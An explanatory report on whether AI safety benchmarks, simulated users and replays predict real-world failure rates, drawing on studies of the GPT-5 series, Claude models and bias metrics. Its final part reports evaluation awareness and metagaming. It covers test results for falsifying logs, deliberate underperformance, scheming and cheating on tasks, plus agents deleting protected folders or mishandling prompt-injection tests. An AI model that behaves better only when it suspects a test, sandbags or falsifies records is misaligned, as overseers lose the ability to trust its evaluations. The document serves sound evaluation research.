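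According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to whatever the model under test has just said, so that the conversation can take a different course each time. A grader then reads the whole conversation and fails the model if any reply was inappropriate. In Anthropic's example, a user seeking help with a romance scam claims to be looking for a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question seems innocent, and the scam is apparent only from the sequence of questions.

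This corrects one fault of a replay, which holds everything constant except the last reply. It also discourages developers from rewarding a model for refusing everything. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic counts it as a failure if a model simply declines to engage with a user in crisis.

The guidance separates observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which check whether an intervention changed that behaviour. Both measure only the model's behaviour. If a developer adds a safeguard and the simulated scam fails more often, the test has shown that the safeguard changed the model's replies, but whether fewer widows lose their savings depends on what the scammer does next.

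Researchers can check how closely simulated users resemble real ones, and the results so far are not encouraging. In the Oxford trial, simulated participants named a relevant condition far more often than real ones did, and their results did not predict which scenarios or models would give people trouble. A language model playing a patient tends to pass on the relevant symptoms and understand the answer, the two steps where people failed.

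The same bias appears in customer service tests. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* reports a Carnegie Mellon study that compared 31 simulators with 451 people acting as customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its turns were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15.3% of human turns. The AI agents under test scored higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people, so a failure rate measured with those simulators would be too low.

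A simulator can also sound human and still make different decisions from real people. Liang Chen compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The simulators behaved much like the customers who paid. Among those who didn't, resistance made up 25.1% of real behaviour but 13.5% of simulated behaviour. The real customers said "not now" and stopped, while the simulated ones went on to ask about the price.

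Better instructions helped only a little. When Chen told the simulators that they could break off the conversation, the overall bias fell to a fifth, but the simulators then resisted more in every group, including the customers who in reality went on to buy. In a small test at Carnegie Mellon, giving the simulator a description of real customers' behavior, based on the study's own findings, lowered its realism score from 70.9 to 64.6.

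In safety tests, the difference between simulated and real users matters most when the danger comes from ordinary human weakness, such as not mentioning a symptom or giving up halfway. It matters less when the developer wants to know whether a persistent attacker could succeed, since a simulated user that never tires may imitate one fairly well. But the resulting failure rate would have the same limits as any other adversarial score.

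Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a document on testing how AI affects users, calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and asks researchers to check them against real usage where they can. It suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with several turns. By the rule of three, a model that passed all 100 could still fail in up to 3% of such conversations, even if the simulated users behaved exactly like real ones.

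### Cost, ethics and delay

Studies with people are expensive, especially when the harm is rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 comes to serious harm in a given period, and a new model would double that rate. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the increase would need about 23,500 people in each group. A company with 700 million weekly users could easily find that many, but a university or a small regulator could not. Even the company would struggle to study harms that affect one person in a million.

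Researchers usually respond by measuring a more common outcome earlier in the chain of events, such as choosing the wrong level of care. This is why the Oxford study could get clear results with a little over a thousand people. But it adds the assumption that the people who choose wrongly on paper are also those who come to harm. Medicine has long used such substitute outcomes, and some have turned out to be misleading.

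The ethical objection is harder to answer. No ethics committee would let a researcher randomly assign suicidal people to receive bad advice, or teach volunteers to make a dangerous virus. Proxy tasks avoid the danger, but the less a task resembles the real one, the weaker the inference. In some cases, a better option is to randomize an improvement. A developer that expects a new version to be safer can release it to users in random order over several weeks and compare those who have it with those who are still waiting. All users keep the existing version until they get the new one, so the experiment doesn't require giving anyone a worse product. Users should still know that they are part of an experiment, and a developer that suspects the old version of doing serious harm should not stagger the release.

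Trials with people also lag behind new models. The Oxford team tested models from 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published their results in February 2026. Hong and colleagues, whose paper appeared the same month, tested models from mid-2025. By September, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra. Neither trial can show how people would do with current models, so the 5.2% is not evidence that today's models give novices little help in a laboratory. Better models might ask patients for the symptoms they forgot to mention, or use a photograph to help a novice through a failed step.

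A trial can't be much faster than the thing it measures. The biology trial took a summer because laboratory work takes that long, and a study of emotional dependence might need a year. So a full trial before every release isn't feasible when new models appear every few months.

Some of the results may stay valid longer than others, though. The rate at which a model names the right disease changes with every release, but the rate at which people leave out a symptom, or choose the wrong item from a list of three, depends on people and probably changes more slowly. A developer could measure those human steps every year or two and combine them with fresh tests of each model. Ibrahim and colleagues rely on the same idea when they suggest turning a proven link into a cheap test. This approach would need a new trial whenever users had good reason to behave differently, for instance if the chatbot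 began asking the questions itself.

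## Whether benchmark levels and rankings carry over to real use

Trials with people take too long to run before every release, so developers still judge a new model mainly by testing its outputs. The score can support three kinds of claims about what will happen after release. The first is about the level of failure, for example that GPT-5.4 will produce harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 replies. The second is about the direction of change, for example that GPT-5.4 will do this more often than GPT-5.2. The third is about the ranking of a group of models from best to worst. A test that gets every level right also gets the directions and the ranking right, but a test can rank models perfectly and still overstate every rate a thousandfold.

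Williams and colleagues provide the best data for checking these claims. For nine categories of disallowed content, they list the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's difficult-prompt test next to the rates they found in ChatGPT traffic.

### Converting a score into a production rate

The table gives the figures for GPT-5.4. The last column shows how much the conversion factor (test failure rate divided by production rate) varied among the four models.

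| Category | Test failure rate | Production rate per 100,000 replies | Conversion factor | Range over four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 | 44–125 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 | 120–1,030 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 | 51–210 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 | 125–930 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 | 330–750 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 | 350–1,310 |
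| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 | 800–1,280 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 | 0–690 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who divided every benchmark failure rate by 280, the median of the seven nonzero factors, would expect 24 cases of sexual content and 60 cases of violence per 100,000 replies. The actual rates were 110 and 14. In the last two categories, GPT-5.4 passed every benchmark item but still failed in production. Its benchmark failure rate there was zero, so scaling it by any factor would still predict no failures.

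The GPT-5.4 card includes a bias test with over 600 prompts that often drew biased answers from an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI chose the prompts to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by a fixed factor of ten to estimate bias in real use. But even if that factor was right for GPT-4o-mini, it could be wrong for a model that fails on different prompts.

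The factors differ between categories partly because some hard situations are more common than others. If a model failed only in hard situations, and at the same rate as on the test, the factor would be one divided by the share of turns that present one. Hard requests for sexual content would then make up one turn in 61, and hard requests for violence one in 1,230. Sexual content is also more common in Yu and colleagues' WildChat figures, at 5.9% of queries compared with 0.8% for violence and extremism.

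The factor also changes from model to model within a category. For hate it was about 1,030 for GPT-5 and about 120 for GPT-5.2. An invented example shows how this can happen when the test and real use contain different mixes of requests:

| Kind of request | Share of test items | Turns per 100,000 in use | Old model's failure rate | New model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks outright for slurs | 90% | 10 | 12% | 0.5% |
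| Asks for a demeaning joke | 10% | 100 | 10% | 17% |

The old model fails 11.8% of the test items and gives 11.2 bad replies per 100,000 turns, so its failure rate on the test is about 1,050 times its rate in use. The new model fails 2.2% of the items but gives 17 bad replies per 100,000 turns, a ratio of about 126. These numbers are close to the real ones. GPT-5 failed 11.7% of the hate items and had a production rate of 11.4, while GPT-5.2 failed 2.1% and had a rate of 17.8. Other mixes would fit equally well, but any explanation has to allow for a model that improved a lot on the test and got worse in use.

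Williams and colleagues tried something more flexible than a fixed multiplier. For each category they fitted a line to the three earlier models:

log(production rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

If α is 1, the production rate is a constant multiple of the test failure rate. If α is 0.5, a model that fails four times as many items should have twice the production rate. The formula was then used to forecast GPT-5.4's production rate from its test score.

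For sexual content, the earlier model that failed the most items had the lowest production rate, and the one that failed the fewest had the highest. The fitted α, recalculated from the published rates, is therefore about −0.96. GPT-5.4 failed slightly more items than any of the three earlier models, so the formula forecast a low rate of 53.9 per 100,000. The observed rate was 110.2, the highest of the four. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 scored zero and the formula forecast a rate of 0.7, but the actual rate was 11.4. For extremism, all three earlier models had scored zero, so there was no real variation to fit a line to.

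Across the nine categories, these converted scores have a median error of about 1.9×, compared with about 1.5× for the replays of real conversations and 1.4× for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Someone who already knew the previous model's production rates would usually have made better predictions by ignoring the difficult-prompt test.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that replays would forecast better than converted scores. The replay had the smaller loss in six of nine categories, and the average difference was just significant (p = 0.047). They don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the converted scores after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts they registered before release, the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Nearly all the replay's net advantage in the corrected analysis comes from sexual content and the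 two categories in which GPT-5.4 scored zero.

A fixed factor would have worked fairly well only for violence, where the factor stayed between 800 and 1,280 for all four models. But a developer could find that out only by measuring production rates for several models, and the next model might not fit the pattern.

### Predicting whether a new model will be better or worse

With nine categories and three successive releases, there are 27 changes to predict. The difficult-prompt test predicted the direction correctly for 16 of them and the replay for 20. Coin tosses would get 16 or more right about 22% of the time and 20 or more about 1%. These percentages are only a rough guide because the categories don't change independently. For the 13 production rates that changed by at least 1.5×, the test was right 7 times and the replay 12 times.

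The test's results would look better without the extremism category. All four models scored zero on the test in that category, which produced three ties, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as an error. The replay got all three changes right. Without extremism, the results were almost the same, with the test right in 16 of 24 cases and the replay in 17. For large changes, the test was right in 7 of 10 cases and the replay in 9.

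But there is a good argument for counting the ties, because the production rate for extremism rose about eighteenfold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and a developer who relied on the test would have had no warning. OpenAI had introduced the difficult prompts because models were doing so well on its earlier tests that it could no longer distinguish them by score. In the extremism category, the new test had the same problem until GPT-5.5 failed 7.5% of the items.

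The test was right all three times for hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors, but wrong all three times for violent wrongdoing. Three changes per category are too few to rule out luck, but the pattern across categories is more informative. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, test failures rose in all eight categories other than extremism, and from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 they fell in all eight. In production, four rates rose and four fell the first time, and three rose and five fell the second. The test scores may largely reflect one general trait, such as how readily a model refuses difficult requests, while production rates also depend on faults specific to each category.

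How the developer collects the items can also bias the comparison. Suppose two models each fail 10% of hard prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If the developer builds a test from prompts that the old model always fails, the old model will fail 100% of it and the new one about 10%, although neither is better. Real models don't fail the same prompts so consistently, so the bias would be smaller. But OpenAI says it built its test around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and any model whose failures supplied some of those cases is at a disadvantage against its successors.

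The scores of older models can also change from one system card to the next. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 failed 16.3% of the items on non-violent wrongdoing. Seven weeks later, in the GPT-5.5 card, the figure was 1.0%. OpenAI says that it takes older models' scores from their latest versions and that the tests are subject to some variation.

Two of these revisions reverse a result that Williams and colleagues had counted as correct. According to the March scores, GPT-5.4 failed more items than GPT-5.2 on hate and on sexual content involving minors, and the production rates did rise. According to the April scores, it failed fewer:

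| Category | GPT-5.2, March score | GPT-5.2, April score | GPT-5.4, both cards | Production rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2.1% | 7.3% | 5.7% | rose 2.2× |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% | 5.2% | 3.4% | rose 1.7× |

With the April scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the test would have been right in 15 of the 27 cases instead of 16, and in 5 of the 13 with large changes instead of 7. The two results in the table would become wrong, but one other would become right, because GPT-5.1's revised failure rate on non-violent wrongdoing is lower than GPT-5's, which matches the fall in production. The conversion factor for hate would also be about 410 for GPT-5.2 instead of 120, so the drop from 1,030 may be due partly to the test and not just to the model.

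In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published another comparison of this kind, stating that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests drawn from production. Given the results for the GPT-5 series, this is weak evidence that Astra will fail less often in ordinary use. The evidence is stronger if the gap is large, neither model scores close to zero, and Astra also does better in OpenAI's replays.

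### Ranking more than two models

A test can get every successive change right and still rank the models badly, as the March scores for hate show:

| Model | Test failure rate | Production rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 |

Both columns go up, down and up again, so the test matched the direction of change in production for all three releases. But the test ranks GPT-5.4 second best, although it was the worst in production, and GPT-5 second worst, although it was the best. The rank correlation between the columns is zero. A developer who checks only whether each model improves on the previous one could miss a slow deterioration over several releases.

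The rank correlation between test and production averages about 0.35 across the eight categories in which the scores varied. It ranges from −0.8 for violent wrongdoing to 0.8 for self-harm and non-violent wrongdoing. With only four models, any one of these correlations could easily be due to chance.

Replaying public conversations seems to work somewhat better. Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models by their failure rates on WildChat and again by their failure rates in production. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 across 18 categories, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a correlation of about 0.6 among five models allows serious mistakes. For example, a ranking that swaps the best and third-best models and gets the rest right has a rank correlation of 0.6.

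The rankings of 11 models from several developers on WildChat and on Anthropic's Petri tool had a much higher rank correlation, 0.973. The two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. Moving one model by two places in otherwise identical rankings would produce both numbers.

This agreement is between two tests, and neither ranking has been checked against real use across developers, because companies don't share their production data. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether the agreement reflects a general safety trait or common faults that also weigh heavily in Petri's overall score. One way to find out would be to rank the models using only Petri's most severe findings and see whether the two rankings still agree.

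A simpler possibility is that both methods mostly reflect a model's age. Newer models tended to do better on both, and two tests whose scores rise with general progress will produce similar rankings even if they measure different things. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative.

Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri chart from release dates. Their grader, GPT-5.4, may favour other OpenAI models because it was trained on similar policies. When they used OpenAI's o3 as the grader, only 5 of 105 model pairs changed order, but o3 could have the same bias.

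### Three tests of one risk

Even tests of the same behaviour can show very different gaps between two models. In December 2025, Anthropic published the results of three tests of how its Claude models respond to people who talk about suicide or self-harm. The first uses single messages, and the figures below are for messages with a clear risk. The second uses longer conversations. In the third, the model continues real conversations that users had shared with Anthropic as feedback. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

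| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Conversation with several turns | 56% | 86% | 78% |
| Real conversation, continued midway | 36% | 91% | 73% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 differ by 1.4 percentage points on single messages and by 55 points on real conversations. The gap also grows, though less sharply, when measured as a ratio of failure rates. Opus 4.1 failed twice as often as Opus 4.5 on single messages, about three times as often in longer conversations and seven times as often in real ones.

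Opus 4.5 does better than Opus 4.1 on all three tests, even though the score levels differ widely between tests. The ranking of the two newer models is less stable. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are practically level on single messages, where both nearly always pass, but Opus 4.5 is clearly ahead on the other two tests. The single-message test is therefore almost no help in choosing between them.

There is also no fixed way to convert scores on one test into scores on another, because which test is harder can depend on the model. Opus 4.1 did worse on the real conversations than on the ones Anthropic wrote, while Opus 4.5 did better on the real ones.

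The test with real conversations doesn't measure how often Claude fails in use. The earlier replies in these conversations came from older Claude models, which sometimes handled them badly, and the new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Anthropic says the test measures whether a newer model can recover from a less aligned version of itself. Anthropic ran all three tests without the standing instructions the model gets on Claude.ai and without the separate program that shows people a helpline link there.

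Results differ more between Anthropic's tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In simulated conversations, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 (lower is better). But when the models continued real conversations in which an older model might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5, which did best on real conversations about self-harm, corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for Haiku 4.5.

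Anthropic thinks this reflects a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users can find excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. It also used a broad set of older conversations for this test without selecting those with bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. This makes the 10% hard to interpret as a failure rate.

### Earlier evidence from tests for bias

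Researchers who study social bias in language software ran into this problem years before chatbots were common. Much of their early work was on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. A popular test, WEAT, measures whether, for example, male words lie closer to words about careers and female words to words about family. Many researchers assumed that reducing this kind of bias would make applications built on the embeddings fairer.

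Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made embeddings more or less biased, built applications on each version, and checked whether the applications' bias changed with the WEAT score. One application identified which person a pronoun referred to. The other detected hate speech, in English or Spanish, and counted as biased if it worked better for one group of targets than for another.

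Across hundreds of trained models, the researchers found no reliable relationship between WEAT scores and results in applications. On the pronoun task, the two had a moderate positive correlation for one method of making embeddings and none for the other. For English hate speech, the share of hateful messages that the application caught correlated positively with WEAT when the researchers altered the finished embeddings, but negatively when they altered the training text. These two patterns cancelled out when the results were pooled.

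Later work found that the result depends on what goes into the two measurements. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure that had correlated strongly with bias in an application.

The earlier study had taken both measurements on the same dataset. When the researchers took the first measurement on a different dataset, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025, so one measure explained 2.5% of the variation in the other).

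*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the experiment by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, but made the two measurements more alike by drawing the WEAT word lists from the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for the pronoun task, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Part of the original negative result therefore came from comparing two different biases. The paper still warns against replacing the pronoun test with WEAT, which might underestimate the bias.

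In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) studied this question in chatbots by comparing three standard tests of gender bias with three more realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. In one standard test, the model must say who "he" is in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." In the bedtime-story task, the model writes about a child who grows up to have one of 40 jobs, and the researchers count how often the child is a boy or a girl.

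The study scored the results in three ways. "Neutrality" is the average gap between the male and female shares for each occupation, "skew" is the overall lean towards men or women, and "stereotype" is the lean towards whichever gender is more common in the job. The choice of measure matters because a model that made every nurse a woman and every carpenter a man would have no skew across those two jobs, but the worst possible score for neutrality.

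Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three standard tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine combinations of task and score, while a model picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. The four Flan-PaLM models that Lum and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern.

Results also varied among the realistic tasks, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories didn't necessarily write balanced language exercises. A more realistic test therefore doesn't help much if it reflects a different use from the one being evaluated. Lum and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves instead of sampling them from users, and they didn't measure any effect on readers. Their study shows that results on the standard tests fail to predict results on the realistic ones, but it doesn't show whether the realistic tests predict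 harm.

### When a ranking carries over

In many areas of machine learning, models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If this pattern held everywhere, a benchmark could rank models correctly for almost any use, even if their scores didn't match their performance in that use. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes work by Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo on when the pattern fails to hold.

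Software that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays shows how benchmark rankings can fail to carry over to real use. In one dataset, many X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that learned to detect the tube would score well on similar images but miss patients who hadn't been treated yet, who most need a diagnosis. A model that ignored the tube and relied on the lung itself might score lower on the benchmark but do better in a clinic.

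A benchmark's ranking of models carries over to a new setting if the shortcuts that raise a model's score also work there. Salaudeen and Koyejo found that such shortcuts still work in many popular benchmarks for testing models on new data, so these benchmarks are poor tests of whether a model relies on shortcuts that will fail elsewhere. They also advise against averaging results over several datasets, because the average can hide a dataset in which the ranking changes.

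A chatbot can also rely on shortcuts. One that refuses any message containing an obviously dangerous word will do well on a test made up of blunt requests. It will also do well in use if most harmful requests are equally blunt, but not if people hint at what they want or reveal it over several turns. An evaluator can check for this shortcut by rewording the test items without the obvious words and seeing whether the models' ranking changes. Rewording won't expose a model that behaves better whenever its input looks like a test. Such a model could rank first on every benchmark and still do badly with real users.

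## Whether models behave the same when they recognise a test

Sampling test items from real use, as Brunswik's representative design requires, corrects the weight each situation gets in a failure rate, but not P(bad | s), the chance of a bad output in situation s. If a model recognises a test and responds differently because of it, that chance differs between the test and production, and even a perfect sample of situations will give the wrong rate.

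For one kind of situation, let a be the share of cases in which the model takes the situation for a test. Let f₁ be its failure rate in those cases and f₀ its failure rate in the rest. Then:

failure rate = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₀

If only a differs between the test and production, subtracting one failure rate from the other gives:

test rate − production rate = (a_test − a_production) × (f₁ − f₀)

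Suppose a model suspects it is being tested on 80% of test items and 5% of real requests. If it fails 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't, its failure rate is 3.6% in the test and 9.6% in production. If it instead fails 10% of the time when it suspects a test and 2% when it doesn't, its failure rate is 8.4% in the test and 2.4% in production. If it fails equally often either way, the test is accurate however easily the model recognises it.

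Researchers know much more about how often models recognise tests than about whether recognition changes what the models do. They can estimate how often it happens by reading transcripts, but to measure its effect on behaviour they need to compare the same situation with and without recognition.

### Identifying a test, mentioning it and acting on it

"Evaluation awareness" can mean that a model can identify a test when asked, that it raises the subject unprompted in its reasoning, or that it behaves differently because it has recognised a test. Only the last of these distorts a failure rate.

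In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models finished interactions, asked whether each one came from a test, and found that the models could often tell.

Unprompted mentions of being tested are also fairly recent. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, recalls in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that he first saw them in Claude Sonnet 3.7. In perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, the model's output included a remark that the scenario could be a test of whether it would abandon its goal.

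OpenAI's alignment researchers later found that such remarks became more common while the company was training its o3 model. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This happened before any safety training, during a stage that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests.

The same researchers use the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised from outside. A model is metagaming if it follows a user's instructions only because a monitor might catch it disobeying, even if it has no view on whether the user is real. A metagaming model can also be wrong about the grading. The researchers describe one that correctly recognises an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction, including the dangerous ones.

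### What GPT-5.2 could tell

Williams and colleagues measured all of this in GPT-5.2 except changed behaviour. They compared real ChatGPT conversations with replays of such conversations and six groups of conventional tests. A separate copy of the model read each complete record and labelled it as a test or real use. Other copies searched the original model's reasoning for metagaming and for statements that it was in an alignment test.

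| Source of the records | Labelled a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing unintended aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
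| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (public mathematics test) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question test) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious cues, such as a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled were tests of a sort, since the users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

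A model that can identify a test may not be considering whether it is in one. The detector recognised every record from the tests for cheating, but GPT-5.2 had mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. The detector had an advantage, because it read the whole record and was asked whether it came from a test, while the model doing the task received the information gradually and had other work to do.

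The replays came close to real use on all three measures, which is encouraging for deployment simulation. But the rates of unprompted mentions are based on small counts, about 54 real conversations and 21 replayed ones. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations. A new model tested before release has to continue conversations that an older model began, and the unfamiliar style might help it recognise the test. Tool use provides more clues. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI warns that a model can spot even a replay of real conversations if the simulated tool results contain inconsistencies. Such inconsistencies may explain why GPT-6 Astra mentioned testing more often in its replayed coding tasks than in the original sessions.

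### Making tests harder to recognise

A model can recognise a test from the test's surroundings, such as a tool that returns implausible results, or from the task itself. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of clue in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Their examples of real use were records of staff at their own institute, the UK AI Security Institute, working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

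A language model summarised the task in each record. The researchers then ran the same tasks in an imitation of Claude Code, with another model simulating the user and the tools. They showed Claude models pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. On these ordinary tasks, the models were poor at telling the two apart. Most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

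The result was different when the researchers used the same imitation for scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to sabotage safety research. All the models could tell these from real work, and they often gave the high stakes and the sensitive subject as their reason. The surroundings had not changed, so the task must have supplied the clue. (The real records all came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one organisation, so other real work might be easier or harder to tell apart.)

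Souly and colleagues argue that clues of this kind do no harm if the same tasks also occur in real use, because the model would then suspect a test equally often in both settings and the first bracket in the formula would be zero. This is right for such tasks, but the researchers also say that models probably don't yet do many of the high-stakes jobs that the tests are about. Those jobs have no real use to compare with, so being given one is good evidence of a test.

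They also found that a model can be better at identifying tests but mention them less often. In some settings, the pre-release Opus 4.5 was 2 to 3 percentage points better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying tests. But without extended reasoning, it mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. A developer that counted only mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

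Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to make the company's own tests more realistic. In Petri, one model (the auditor) invents a scenario and plays everyone in it except the model under test. Anthropic made two changes:

- A classifier now checks each of the auditor's messages before the model under test sees it, and demands a rewrite if the message is implausible.
- Researchers rewrote the scenarios by hand. They added specific names and places, removed wording that announced a lack of oversight, and made the opportunities for misbehaviour subtler and later.

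Anthropic tried both changes on ten models. For Claude models, the rate of test awareness fell by a median of 21.7% with the new scenarios alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both. These are relative reductions, so a model that had shown awareness in 40% of runs would still show it in about 21% with both changes.

Misbehaviour stayed at broadly similar levels in most models after Anthropic revised the scenarios to reduce awareness of being tested. If that awareness had been restraining the models, they should have behaved worse as it fell. The result is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic guided its revisions by looking for stated awareness and has no firm evidence of how much unstated awareness fell, so the models may still have suspected a test without writing it down.

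Drastic action that nobody had requested did become rarer in several models. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because some models missed the opportunity, which now came late in the conversation among mundane details. A model that misses the opportunity is scored as passing, even though its response to the temptation was not tested. Changing a test's realism can therefore lower the failure rate without changing how the model would respond if it noticed the opportunity.

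OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warned in December 2026 that a test setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. The previous month, the company had reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as the blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He infers that later versions will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes its approach. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the increase is consistent with the earlier findings.

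### Evidence that behaviour changes

OpenAI's alignment researchers write that o3's remarks about being in a test causally influenced how often it misbehaved. Their wider data show why nobody should expect the influence always to run the same way. Between a late stage of o3's training and its release, two tests changed as follows:

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log under pressure | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
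| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Metagaming and misbehaviour fell together in one test and rose together in the other. These figures don't show that one caused the other, because the training in between changed many things at once. The researchers also can't yet tell whether metagaming fell because the model had started behaving well for the right reasons or because it had stopped putting its reasoning about the test into words.

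Experimenters can get better evidence by adding a clue that the task is a test and measuring whether behaviour changes. *WARP*, a study of agents that use a web browser, did this with tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. Telling the agents explicitly that the task was an evaluation reduced the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points on one benchmark. A neutral statement of the same length did not, so the extra text alone can't explain the drop. When asked, the six models in the study labelled more than half of the records from each of the four benchmarks as tests. Such benchmarks may therefore make agents look more resistant to attack than they are.

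Effects like this need replication. An independent researcher ran 16,000 trials in which some prompts told the model that it was being evaluated, and at first attributed a 22-percentage-point shift in one model's behaviour to its remarks about being tested. *The prompt is the tell not the reasoning trace*, the follow-up post, reports that the effect disappeared in a preregistered test on a new sample. The model's written reasoning did not reliably predict whether its behaviour would change.

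The largest comparison with real work, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), points in the opposite direction from *WARP*. It studies what OpenAI's agents do when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. It compares a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar moments in anonymised records of real work in Codex. All six models did worse in the test.

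Infobae reports that the agent acted properly less often in test cases than in real ones, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points depending on the model. It also reports that in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were in an evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

Hsu and Arnesen found that awareness of being tested did not alone explain the models' worse behaviour, since telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. The agent's success depended on what it thought the evaluation was for. It succeeded in 61.3% of runs where it correctly inferred that it should respect the warning, but in 22.8% of runs where it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection. The success rate for all runs was 46.1%.

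Suppose an agent is tidying a code library and finds a note telling it not to delete a certain folder. In real work, the note probably comes from a colleague, and the agent leaves the folder alone. In an artificial setting, the note may look like a planted instruction that a well-behaved agent is supposed to ignore, so the agent deletes the folder in an attempt to pass. Orne's demand characteristics affect people in experiments in much the same way.

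The difference between 61.3% and 22.8% could also arise because the cases that look most like prompt injection are harder, or because the models that guess wrong are worse at the task in general. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also told agents what the evaluation was testing. Naming the right objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it, so beliefs about the objective are not only a by-product of difficult cases. But telling a model that the test is about respecting warnings is also a strong hint to respect them, and a model that did not suspect a test would probably follow that hint too. The experiment shows that a stated objective can change behaviour, but not how much of the gap comes from the objectives that models guess for themselves.

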